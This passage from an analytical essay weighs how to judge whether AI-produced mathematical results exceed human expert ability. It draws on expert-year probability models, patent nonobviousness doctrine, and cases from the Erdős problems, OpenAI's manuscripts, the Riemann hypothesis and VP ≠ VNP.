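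The table applies this to the next ten expert-years. In its last two columns, a problem is "hard" if experts would need more than a hundred expert-years on average to solve it ($\lambda < 0.01$). The likelihood ratio compares "hard" with "not hard".

| Failed expert-years so far | Chance that ten more succeed | Chance that the problem is hard | Likelihood ratio for "hard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 1 |
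| 1 | 48% | 10% | 1.1 |
| 10 | 33% | 18% | 2.1 |
| 90 | 9% | 63% | 16 |
| 300 | 3% | 95% | about 200 |

One failed expert-year barely changes the estimated chance that further work will solve a problem, but ninety lower it greatly. The formula does not include calendar years, so a problem that dates from 1950 but has received only one expert-year of work is nearly as likely to be solved in the next ten expert-years as it was in 1950.

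In 1960 a patent appeals court similarly held that the passage of time alone did not prove an invention nonobvious. Robbins was more willing to rely on time, and his view is reasonable for commercial products. If a defect has cost an industry money for twenty years, people have probably tried to fix it, even if no record of their work survives. We can't presume the same of a mathematical curiosity that nobody loses money by ignoring.

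The choice of prior matters a lot at the start but very little after a long record of failure. With a prior mean of 1 solution per expert-year, the chance of success in the first ten expert-years is 91 percent, compared with 17 percent for a prior mean of 0.02. After ninety expert-years of failure, the chances of success in the next ten are 10 percent and 7 percent, respectively.

The assumption of a constant rate is more troublesome. Experts who had the same teachers tend to try the same methods, so the tenth attempt may nearly repeat the first. If only nine of those ninety expert-years were spent on new approaches, only those nine count, and the chance that ten more succeed goes back up to about 34 percent. Failed attempts can also produce partial results that make the next attempt easier. Simply adding up the years will therefore usually overstate how hard the problem is now.

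### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems in papers and talks over several decades. He offered cash prizes for some of them, which indicate how hard he thought those problems were. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects the problems on a website that marks each one as open or solved. They have become a popular test for AI because many are short and precise, and because any solution to a problem labeled "open" sounds like a discovery.

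In October 2025 that label misled people. According to Scientific American, a mathematician named Sawhney was trying out ChatGPT as a way to check the literature, and when he gave it one of the problems, it found a reference. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave to work for OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven. Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to Erdős problems. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that he deleted the post after a backlash. Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) adds that Bloom had pointed out within days that the solutions were already in print, and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing.

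Mathematicians had already solved these problems, and the site listed them as open only because Bloom had not come across the solutions. Weil's post nevertheless implied that the problems had defeated mathematicians for decades. Some solutions were very hard to find. Google's Gemini later found that an offhand remark deep in a 1981 paper settled problem 1089, although the paper's author had not realized it. Finding such a remark is useful, and people had evidently failed to do it, but it shows skill at searching the literature. Their failure also suggests that few people had cared about the problem, since someone who did would probably have looked harder.

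Tao started a web page with a more careful record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. Drawing on that page, Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems to "solved" since October 2025. Most of that help was literature search, so a count of newly "solved" problems is weak evidence of how hard they were until someone has separated the new solutions from those found in existing papers.

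The website may be improving the evidence. Quanta Magazine reports that in early November the mathematician van Doorn posted partial progress on one problem, made without AI. Later that day Tao commented that he had found a flaw, but after some back and forth he agreed that the argument worked. A few such exchanges give a problem a documented history of skilled attention, which most of Erdős's problems lacked when they existed only in old papers.

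#### Proofs and counterexamples

In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled an Erdős problem that did have such a history. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than $n$. The model found a counterexample. Mentat notes that Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI seven months earlier, was among the mathematicians who coauthored a paper verifying the counterexample.

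In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) observed in August that large language models had solved almost all of their most famous problems by finding counterexamples, although they could also prove difficult statements. His examples included the unit-distance problem, the Jacobian conjecture, and two of ten results that OpenAI had just announced. One of those two was the first example of a "non-sofic" group, an algebraic object that finite ones cannot approximate in a certain sense.

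Mathematicians who believe a conjecture mostly try to prove it. If it is false, those attempts were bound to fail, however easy the counterexample may have been to find. An estimate of how hard it was to find should therefore rest mainly on the years people spent looking for one, and for a widely believed conjecture there may be few. The failed proofs still count for something, because people who get stuck on a proof often learn where a counterexample might be. They also show that the field's leading experts misjudged whether the conjecture was true, which is different from lacking the skill to find a counterexample.

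OpenAI's ten results also show why the cost of a solution is hard to interpret by itself. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's commercial prices. If nobody had tried these problems, the low price would suggest that they were easy. But Gowers had heard enough talks to think that the existence of a non-sofic group was among the most important open questions in group theory. He had not necessarily expected to see another of the problems, from Ramsey theory (a branch of combinatorics), solved in his lifetime. The low price is therefore better evidence that the model was strong than that the problems were easy.

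### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 raised the same questions on a much larger scale. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. The 722 manuscripts offered solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects, about 9 percent of those posed. Publishing the total was helpful because 372 successes out of 400 attempts would suggest a much easier list than 372 out of 4,000.

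It does not show how hard any single problem was. A generation of specialists may have tried and failed to solve some of the 372, while others may be questions that someone wrote at the end of a paper and nobody read. Telling them apart would require finding out who had worked on each problem, for how long and with what methods. Usually only a few specialists know this, and they may not have written it down, because mathematicians rarely publish their failures.

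*Mathematics and AI* (Goldberg, 2026) supplies a little of the missing record. Goldberg, an Oxford researcher who works at the intersection of combinatorics, probability and theoretical computer science, writes that since the end of July it has become possible to solve some difficult problems with a single prompt, including some that she had tried and failed to solve herself. She clearly has the skill and knows the literature, and her attempts were probably recent enough that little in the state of the art had changed since then apart from the AI. But she is only one person, and unless she spent many years on a problem, the expert-year model would put her attempt near the top of the table, where failure changes little. Her testimony would be much stronger if twenty of her colleagues reported the same about the same problem.

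The model's successes are not a random sample of the list either. A problem that the model solves with one prompt is probably easier than the average problem with the same history. But if a problem's difficulty for the model tracks its difficulty for experts, learning that the model solved it can at most double the estimate of $\lambda$. After ninety failed expert-years, the estimate would rise from 0.01 to no more than 0.02, so the problem would still look hard.

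#### Failure makes a claimed solution less likely to be right

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Three out of 722 is a small share, but one day is too short to find most errors. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026).

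A long history of failed attempts makes it less likely that a new solution is correct. Suppose a model writes a convincing but wrong proof for one problem in a hundred, whatever the difficulty. If the problems are easy enough for it to solve one in five, about 95 percent of its convincing proofs are right. If it can solve only one in a hundred, about half are right. A convincing proof therefore deserves the least trust on the problems whose solutions would be the best evidence of superhuman ability. Without a separate check, such as a machine-checked proof, the history of failure cannot support a strong conclusion about the model.

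### The Riemann hypothesis

Unlike an obscure Erdős problem, the Riemann hypothesis is famous, and people had wanted a proof since the nineteenth century. David Hilbert put it on his list of problems in 1900, and a century later the Clay Mathematics Institute made it one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, with a reward of $1 million. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, notes that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove it for more than 160 years. They included some of the best number theorists of every generation, so ignorance of the literature cannot plausibly explain all of their failures.

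Nobody knows how many expert-years experts spent on the problem. Many number theorists probably avoided attacking it directly, because years of work with almost no hope of success are bad for a career. But the conclusion does not need a precise figure. If only the last thirty years count and the equivalent of ten people worked on the problem full time, the total is 300 expert-years. That is the last row of the table, with a likelihood ratio of about 200 in favor of "hard". By contrast, if an Erdős problem has been open for sixty years but has received only six months of work in total, ten more expert-years would still have a 49 percent chance of solving it.

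The condition about the state of the art is harder to meet. Tao's early impression was that the November 2026 proof drew on modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program. Robert Langlands proposed that program in 1967, more than a century after Riemann stated his hypothesis. Earlier mathematicians did not have this theory, so their failures are weak evidence of how hard the proof was for someone who did. This is a good reason to count thirty years of failed attempts rather than 167.

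The state of the art also advanced shortly before the full proof. The "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" is a weaker statement, roughly that the zeros of the zeta function stay at least some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) appeared on October 19, a month before Alpöge released his proof of the full hypothesis. Experts had already unpacked the AI's proof of the weaker statement, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering". Alpöge had been working for months by then, but to whatever extent the full proof relied on ideas from the weaker one, the long record of failure shows the difficulty of the October breakthrough. Mathematicians had only a few weeks to try and fail to get from that result to the full hypothesis.

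The earlier mathematicians were also looking for a proof that a person could write. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, estimates that the proof's 17 million lines probably exceed all the Lean code humans have ever written. No earlier mathematician spent years looking for a proof that long, because nobody could have finished writing it. Their failures are good evidence that a short proof is hard to find, but the evidence that this proof was beyond unaided experts comes mainly from its length.

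### Does solving a famous problem still show insight?

Until recently, if generations had failed to solve a famous problem with existing methods, mathematicians could infer that a successful proof almost certainly contained a new one. In a declaration published by Tao (2026) in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, describe famous problems as "landmarks and lighthouses" for measuring progress and say that solving one has been "a certain sign of new insights and interesting methods".

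The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark. They write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could damage the field. When a person solves a problem, mathematicians spend years discussing and simplifying the solution until graduate students can learn it from a textbook. The companies often rush to announce results without isolating the new ideas or properly citing earlier work. The declaration came out in September, two months before the Riemann proof, which was an extreme example of a solution that came with no explanation.

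The best reply is *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), by Timothy Gowers, himself a Fields medallist. Gowers agrees with much of the declaration, including its view that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about eleven he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered what happens when one keeps taking differences between successive powers, and he later understood that topic much better as a result. However, he doesn't accept that all mathematicians solve problems for the sake of understanding. Some do, but others want understanding because it helps them solve problems, and many are somewhere in between. He thinks the declaration might seem to imply that people like him have the wrong temperament.

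Gowers is right to object to the word "only", because a mathematician who has always wanted to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true would gain something of value from learning the answer, even without an explanation. His reply does not answer the worry that mathematicians who are given unexplained results may lose the habit of explaining them. He does not claim that it does, and he agrees that mathematics faces a crisis.

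In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of results they publish. He says it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing what the profession chose to count. In the other response, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that if celebrated problems turn out to be fairly easy for AI, this would "itself be a discovery".

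Nguyen's point needs some care, because a problem is hard or easy only for someone. If a model solves in an afternoon a problem that number theorists could not solve in thirty years, the problem was still hard for them, but human failure no longer predicts how hard a problem will be for a machine. The roughly 3,600 problems on OpenAI's list for which it released no results may be a better guide to what machines find hard, although the model made only one serious attempt at many of them.

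The medallists' argument is about what a solution is worth. It doesn't weaken the inference from others' failure to a problem's difficulty, but it does weaken the further inference from difficulty to insight. That inference was reliable when getting past a long-standing obstacle required a new idea, but a machine that can carry a known method through millions of lines may not need one. Mathematicians now have to read an AI proof to find out whether it contains a new idea, as they did with the quasi-Riemann proof. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes that they get academic credit for this work, with universities rewarding a new and compelling "motivated explanation" much as they have rewarded the first proof of an open problem.

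## Independent rediscovery, and experts who use AI themselves

Other people's failures suggest that a problem was hard, but if someone else solves it independently at about the same time, it was probably easier than it looked. Patent lawyers call this "simultaneous solution", one of the few indicators that count against an inventor. Hand used it against the refrigerator patents.

Someone who independently reaches the same answer has done what other experts supposedly could not, which makes it less likely that the answer was beyond them. The agreement also makes the answer more likely to be correct, because two people who work separately seldom make the same mistake.

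### When a second solution counts

The second solver must not have seen the first solution. Robbins notes in *Subtests of "Nonobviousness"* that the Patent Office kept applications secret until it issued the patent, so independence was easier to prove for solutions reached before then. An AI model needs a similar cutoff. If its training data include the first solution, or if it can search the web after publication, its answer isn't independent, even if nobody deliberately showed it the solution.

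Both solvers must also have faced the same state of the art. Robbins meant only this by "simultaneous", and either solution may have come first. A long gap between them suggests that a new development made the later one easier. How long is too long depends on how fast the field moves. In fields where researchers rely on AI, a few weeks may be too long, because a new model may have come out in between.

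The rediscoverer's skill and effort also matter. If a novice finds the solution, experts presumably could have found it too. An expert's solution shows only that experts could find it, which may not invalidate a patent but is strong evidence against a claim that the contribution exceeds expert ability. A solution that took someone a week is stronger evidence against that claim than one that took a large team several years.

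Finally, the two solutions must be similar enough to compare. This is easy for a mathematical theorem, because any valid proof shows that the theorem was within reach. Two machines that do the same job, however, may have little in common. Robbins suggested borrowing a test from infringement cases, which asks whether people in the field treat the two methods as ordinary alternatives. He admitted that applying the test often takes technical knowledge, which judges had hoped not to need.

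The expert-year model from the discussion of failed attempts can also show how much a second solution should count. If $T$ expert-years of work end in one independent solution, the distribution of the solution rate $\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda e^{-(10+T)\lambda}$. The chance that the problem is "hard", again meaning $\lambda < 0.01$, is then

$$P(\text{hard}) = 1-(1+x)e^{-x}, \qquad x = \frac{10+T}{100}$$

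| Expert-years of work | Chance that the problem is hard if all of them fail | Chance that it is hard if they end in one independent solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 90 | 63% | 26% |
| 300 | 95% | 82% |

One independent solution nearly rules out that a problem was hard if experts had spent a total of 10 years on it. It changes the estimate of difficulty much less if they had spent 300 years, because one success in 300 expert-years is still a very low rate.

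### When nobody else finds the answer

Robbins thought that the lack of a second solution should not help a patent owner at all, because it can have causes other than difficulty. Perhaps nobody else was trying, or someone succeeded and kept quiet because there is little credit for coming second. The evidence may also be in another company's files, and in an industry with a few dominant firms that respect one another's patents, no one has much reason to bring it out.

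Suppose a fairly easy problem would take experts ten expert-years to solve on average, and other groups put in one expert-year before the first solution appears. The chance that none of them solves it is still 90 percent, compared with over 99 percent for a truly hard problem. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.1, so the lack of another solution is almost no evidence that the problem is hard. Most people stop looking once the solution is public, so waiting longer doesn't help.

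A missing second solution becomes informative only if many capable people were looking, and then the evidence is really their failure.

### Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP on one day

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later that day. Leslie Valiant conjectured this in the late 1970s as an algebraic counterpart to P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. Valiant's conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers called a matrix. Both add up the same products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. A circuit that only adds and multiplies can compute the determinant of an *n*-by-*n* matrix with a number of operations that grows like a power of *n*. Valiant conjectured that this is impossible for the permanent.

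Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two results. For some positive constant *c*, which may differ between the proofs, a circuit for the permanent needs at least

$$e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}} \text{ operations (Anthropic)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad e^{c(\log n)^{5/4}} \text{ operations (OpenAI)}$$

Any fixed power $n^k$ equals $e^{k\log n}$, so both bounds eventually exceed every power of $n$. Anthropic's bound grows faster, so it is the stronger result.

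A news item by miho on the Czech site Root.cz, *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, describes the OpenAI and Anthropic proofs as independent. In *两大AI公司同日公布"VP≠VNP"问题证明*, published in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, 张 (2026) reports that the proofs were released about four hours apart and share some ideas but differ at key steps. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, also thought the techniques looked similar at first glance. Both proofs use a difficult compression step and then diagonalization, an old method of constructing something that differs from every item on a list.

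Four hours is very little time to turn a rival's proof into a different one with its own Lean version, though an AI system might manage it. A company copying the proof would probably also have matched the stronger bound. But a rumor about the approach could have passed from one company to the other, and the release times don't show when either found its proof. A company with a finished proof has good reason to publish within hours of a competitor.

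If the proofs were independent, at least two AI systems could solve the problem in late 2026, so neither company can claim an ability that the other lacks. This tells us very little about what people can do without AI. We would expect two new systems to solve the problem at about the same time if they are much stronger than mathematicians, but also if mathematicians could have solved it and had simply missed the right idea. The likelihood ratio for "beyond unaided experts" is therefore close to 1.

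The better evidence on that question is the 47 years in which nobody found a proof. But some of the effort in those years went into Ketan Mulmuley's geometric complexity theory, a long-running research program aimed at a closely related question about permanents and determinants, and neither proof uses it. The 47 years are therefore clearer evidence of how hard Mulmuley's approach was than of how hard the successful one was.

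### Proving a published result again

The second solution, a very different one, concerns matrix multiplication. Multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about $n^\omega$ arithmetic operations, where $\omega$ is called the exponent. The method taught in school has an exponent of 3. Volker Strassen lowered it to about 2.81 in the late 1960s, and decades of further work brought it to about 2.37. OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 included a method that lowers it to 9/4, or 2.25. On November 24 the company released a proof that no method can do better. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that outside researchers have since re-proved the October result.

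They did this after OpenAI had published the method, so their work is good evidence that the method is correct and that specialists can understand it, but almost no evidence that they could have discovered it. Undergraduates, for example, routinely prove theorems that took the best mathematicians of an earlier century years to find.

A re-proof that is much shorter than the original can also mislead readers into thinking the result was easy all along, when the people who shortened the proof had the original to guide them.

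#### Knowing that an answer exists

Knowing that a solution exists can help even someone who has not seen it. A chess player who hears that a position contains a forced win will look for it much longer than one who meets the same position in a game. Knowing the result also shows a researcher which direction to work in. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2. If they had learned only that it was 9/4, they would have had reason to stop looking for faster methods and start looking for a proof that none exist.

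The news would have helped less with VP ≠ VNP, because researchers already expected the conjecture to be true and would have learned only that a proof was attainable.

Robbins did not think that knowing a solution existed disqualified a second solver. If someone who knew only that found the solution quickly, he considered this an effective "laboratory demonstration" that skilled people would have found it obvious once they had a reason to look. This is fair when they lacked only a reason to look. But a researcher who has spent ten years trying to prove a false statement already had a reason, and learning that the statement is false gives her part of the answer.

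### Reproduction as a deliberate test

One can ask someone to produce a second solution instead of waiting for one to turn up. In *Everything Is Obvious*, Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, proposes this as a test for patents. He thinks that once AI systems do most of the inventing in a field, the law should compare inventions with what those systems can do. A patent examiner or judge would first find out how widely people in the field use such systems, then choose one or more to represent the average worker. If the chosen system could reproduce the invention easily enough, the invention would count as obvious.

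For example, an examiner might give a system all the prior art and public data about petroleum catalysts, then give it a day to design a new catalyst. If two systems dominate the field, the examiner could reject a patent when either system reproduces the invention, or only when both do. Abbott prefers the second rule, because the first would count a leading system's inventions as obvious merely because that system had made them. He thought at the time that testimony from people who knew the systems would be more practical than running them. Running them is more practical now that strong models are easy to query.

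Abbott saw that his test needs limits. A program that produces partly random output might reproduce almost anything, given a few million years. A health insurer's AI system might also find a new use for an old drug by analyzing members' private records, and another copy of the system would not find it without those records.

Ni considers both difficulties more serious than Abbott does. Abbott expects private data to matter less as systems improve, but Ni doubts this will happen in drug development, which needs many kinds of data from different stages. The person of ordinary skill has access only to public information, so a fair test would withhold much of what the original inventors used. Ni also sees no good way to decide how many attempts to allow.

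The number of attempts can decide the result. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, a hundred attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and a thousand will almost certainly include one. An examiner who chooses the number afterwards can reach either verdict. It would be better to fix the number in advance and report how often the system succeeded and what each attempt cost, rather than just yes or no. The examiner also needs a way to recognize a success. If a model produces one good design among a thousand and only an expert who already knows the answer can pick it out, the model has not really reproduced the invention.

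For an AI contribution, the test should use a model that has no internet access and whose training ended before the contribution became public. Even then, success would show only that the model that made the contribution was not exceptional among AI systems. To find out whether people could have done the same, people would have to try.

#### A version with human experts

A test with human experts would begin before the developer published the contribution. An independent organization would recruit specialists who had not heard about it, give them the problem without the answer, and pay each to work on it for a fixed time, perhaps a month. The organization would decide beforehand which tools they could use and what would count as a solution. Developers already collect similar human baselines for scored tests, but those usually involve questions written for the test, whereas these specialists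 would work on the problem that the AI system had solved.

The wording of the problem can give away part of the answer. Asking experts to "prove that VP and VNP are different" reveals which way the answer goes, while asking them to "determine whether they are different" does not. In engineering, a precise statement of the problem may already contain half of the invention. The organizers could measure part of this effect by telling a randomly chosen half of the experts that a solution exists, then comparing the two groups to see how much that knowledge helps.

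The results would need careful interpretation, because a small group can fail to solve a problem that the whole field would solve. The table assumes that each expert independently has the same chance of solving the problem in the time allowed.

| Each expert's chance of success | Chance that all 20 experts in a test fail | Chance that at least one of 200 experts in the field succeeds |
|---|---|---|
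| 0.1% | 98% | 18% |
| 1% | 82% | 87% |
| 2% | 67% | 98% |
| 5% | 36% | Over 99.9% |

Suppose all twenty experts fail. This would be the most likely outcome even if each had a 2 percent chance of succeeding, but then someone in a field of two hundred would almost certainly have found the solution within a month. Twenty failures are fairly good evidence that a contribution was beyond a typical expert, but poor evidence that it was beyond the field. If the experts had similar training, the evidence would be weaker still, as it is with past failures.

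This test suits problems that an expert might solve in weeks. We would learn nothing from another month of failure on the Riemann hypothesis. For very hard problems, the organizers could reveal the solution gradually and record how much of it the experts needed to finish. An expert who needs only the first idea was much closer to the answer than one who needs nine tenths of the argument.

The main practical obstacle is that the developer would have to keep its result secret for a month or more, and few companies will agree to this when a competitor may be only hours behind.

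### Experts who use AI

Anyone who runs such a test has to decide whether the experts may use AI. Patent law faces the same choice, because the person of ordinary skill is assumed to have the tools that are ordinary in the field. The Federal Circuit uses five factors to determine the level of skill, including the education of workers in the field and how fast the field changes. In *Machines of Ordinary Skill in the Art*, Abbott (2019) would add a sixth, "technologies used by active workers". If AI systems that can invent become the standard way of doing research in a field, he would replace the skilled person with the AI system.

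Abbott illustrates the first step with an old dispute between Mobil and Amoco over catalysts for refining petroleum. Mobil's expert thought a skilled person would have a bachelor's degree, Amoco's expert thought a doctorate, and the court settled on a master's degree with two or three years of experience. Abbott imagines giving that person a computer with a database of every catalyst from every field of science. With the database, a design very close to one used to make ammonia would be obvious, though a petroleum chemist might have missed it before. As the tools improve, the standard rises, and Abbott thinks everything may one day be obvious to an ordinary computer.

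Perritt (2026), in *Flash of Inspiration*, also worries that AI could make every invention obvious, but believes that inventions that come from sudden insight will remain patentable. He thinks AI can reproduce the methodical experiment he associates with Thomas Edison, but not the insight he associates with Nikola Tesla.

This is hard to reconcile with the mathematics of 2026. According to 张, the Cambridge researcher Tom Gur told *New Scientist* that the work on VP ≠ VNP went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before. The models may have got there by methodical search rather than anything like insight. If so, methodical search can produce results that seemed to need insight, and Perritt's distinction no longer protects the inventor. Nobody can tell from a finished invention whether search or insight produced it.

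Courts have only begun to deal with the question. In *AliveCor v. Apple* (2025), a dispute over patents on wearable heart monitors, the Federal Circuit accepted that a person of ordinary skill could have access to machine learning. Ni treats the decision as a source of new uncertainty because the court did not explain how advanced that machine learning should be. But machine learning came up because some of the patent claims used it to detect irregular heartbeats, so the case may bear only on whether a skilled person would put machine learning into a heart monitor, not on whether that person would have an AI system to help with the inventing.

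According to Ni, the scholar Gurgula proposes dealing with the uncertainty by assuming that the skilled person has the best AI system available. An English court once took a similar view of laboratory equipment. Ni objects that American law requires ordinary skill, not the best, and that a judge would struggle to establish years later which system was the best on a particular date.

#### Does long-felt need survive?

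If AI can make almost anything look obvious, patent owners may depend more on indirect evidence. Daniele Fabris argued in 2020 that long-felt need could provide much of this evidence for drugs. In Ni's summary of the argument, juries readily accept that sick people need treatment, and they can recognize a long wait for a drug without understanding how an AI model designed it.

Ni thinks AI weakens this evidence in two ways. A skilled person with AI finds more things obvious, so this evidence has to be stronger to change the result. AI also helps several competitors solve a problem at about the same time, which leaves less time for a need to become long-felt and produces rival solutions that count against the patent.

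*AlphaFold 3, AI, Antibody Patents, the Future of Broad Pharmaceutical Patent Claims* (Bargmann and Bohrer, 2025) quotes Mark Lemley, a patent scholar at Stanford, who suggested that simultaneous invention can defeat an argument from long-felt need when an "exogenous shock" such as AI means that "everyone could easily achieve what they had long been unable to do". Suppose that chemists fail for twenty years to find a drug for some disease, then a new model comes out in March and four companies have a working molecule by June. The model's arrival explains the sudden success better than any one company's brilliance does.

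Lemley is right about the companies, since each did what the other three could also do. The twenty years still show that chemists without the model could not easily find the drug, and that part of Fabris's argument is still correct. The two positions conflict only if "expert" has to mean the same thing before and after March.

### Beyond unaided experts, or beyond experts with AI

A contribution may therefore be beyond unaided experts without being beyond experts who use AI. The reverse is hardly possible, because an expert who has an AI system can always ignore it. The same piece of evidence can bear on one of these claims and not on the other:

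| Evidence | Beyond unaided experts? | Beyond experts with AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Experts failed for decades before they had AI | For | Little effect |
| Experts solved it independently, using a public AI model | Little effect | Against |
| An expert solved it independently, without AI | Against | Against |
| Experts tried hard with the best AI models and failed | For | For |

A result about networks from November 2026 belongs in the first two rows. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Computer scientists knew one method that found such a tree in time very nearly proportional to the size of the network, and another that made the time exactly proportional by using random choices. For decades they could not reach exact proportionality without randomness. Aaronson mentions that his wife Dana, also a computer scientist,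 worked on the problem for about two years. Then Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution and wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They checked the argument and made it simpler and clearer.

The decades of failure suggest that the problem was very hard for people working without AI, but three specialists solved it with a model that OpenAI had already released. Someone without their training might have gotten the same ideas from the model but would have had trouble telling whether the ideas were correct.

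Whether a proof exceeds what "experts with AI" can do also depends on which AI they have. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP came from an internal research version of Claude, as 张 reports, and most mathematicians had no access to it. Experts inside two companies may have been able to find the proof when experts with public models could not. That difference can disappear within months, when a comparable model goes on sale.

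The claim about unaided experts does not go out of date in this way, but it is becoming harder to test. Nearly all the evidence for it comes from the years before mathematicians and engineers had strong AI systems. A problem first posed in 2027 will have no record of unaided attempts, because most people who try it will use AI from the start. To find out whether the problem was beyond unaided experts, someone would have to pay a group of them to work on it without AI.

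## Expert praise, doubt and failure to understand

Asking experts what they think of an AI's answer costs much less than paying them to work on the problem for a month. They may praise the answer, be surprised by its form, or be unable to follow it, or they may have said beforehand that nobody could solve the problem. All four can make a result look impressive, but they have different causes, and some are much better evidence than others that the result exceeds expert ability.

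Patent courts seldom use these kinds of evidence. Darrow reports that among the opinions Mandel studied, 13 percent considered unexpected results, 6 percent skepticism and 5 percent acclaim.

### Praise after the result

In *Subtests of "Nonobviousness"*, Robbins explains how a court infers from highly skilled people's opinions of an invention whether it would have been obvious to people with less skill. He prefers the published opinions of textbook authors, professors and trade journals to testimony from witnesses hired for a trial. Competitors' praise can count too, for instance when a rival calls the product revolutionary, but the court has to know whether the rival gained anything by saying so. Darrow adds that praise is stronger evidence when it is selective, as with a prize.

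The inference works because the experts giving the praise are more skilled than the people who supposedly could not have made the invention. It doesn't work for a contribution said to exceed the best experts' ability, because there is nobody more skilled to ask. An expert who says "this is excellent" may only mean that it is useful. An expert's account of their own failure, such as "I worked on this for two years and got nowhere", is better evidence than praise.

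Experts also praise work because it is elegant or comes from a famous laboratory. They may praise an idea as new because they haven't seen the paper it came from.

#### Research ideas before and after anyone tried them

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, tested how experts rate AI ideas when they don't know the source. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, to write one idea each. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. The team used a language model to put every idea into the same style, and 79 researchers then reviewed them blind. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference.

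The study compared the AI system's top-ranked ideas with fairly ordinary human ideas, not the best that experts could do. The writers, mostly doctoral students, spent an average of five and a half hours on the task and placed their idea at about the top 43 percent of their own past ideas. The AI system generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and submitted the ones it ranked highest.

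The reviewers also often disagreed. Si and colleagues randomly split them into two groups and checked how often one group's choice of the best and worst ideas matched the other's scores. They matched 56.1 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent. By the same measure, agreement was 71.9 percent for papers submitted to a major AI conference, whose reviewers could see experimental results.

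In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to implement either an AI idea or a human one, without telling them which. Each researcher wrote a short paper, after spending an average of 103 hours on the project. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code blind.

| Average score (1 to 10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
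|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The human ideas had higher final scores on all four measures, but with only 43 projects those differences could be due to chance. The fall in the AI scores is much clearer, since they fell significantly more than the human scores on every measure.

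The novelty scores are the most informative. Spending 100 hours on an idea does not make it less new, yet the AI ideas lost a full point while the human ideas' scores did not change. The first reviewers had probably been scoring, in part, how new the proposals sounded. Among the AI ideas, those that had most excited the first reviewers tended to excite the later reviewers somewhat less.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models, so neither study shows how good AI research ideas are now. The studies are better evidence about reviewers, who still have to rate most proposals before anyone has tried them.

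#### Looking for the source

A reviewer who looks for merit may miss plagiarism. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) instead told 13 experts to assume plagiarism and look for the source. The experts examined 50 AI-generated research documents. Thirty-six were new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi had made with Si's system, and the rest were examples that earlier teams had published to show what their systems could do.

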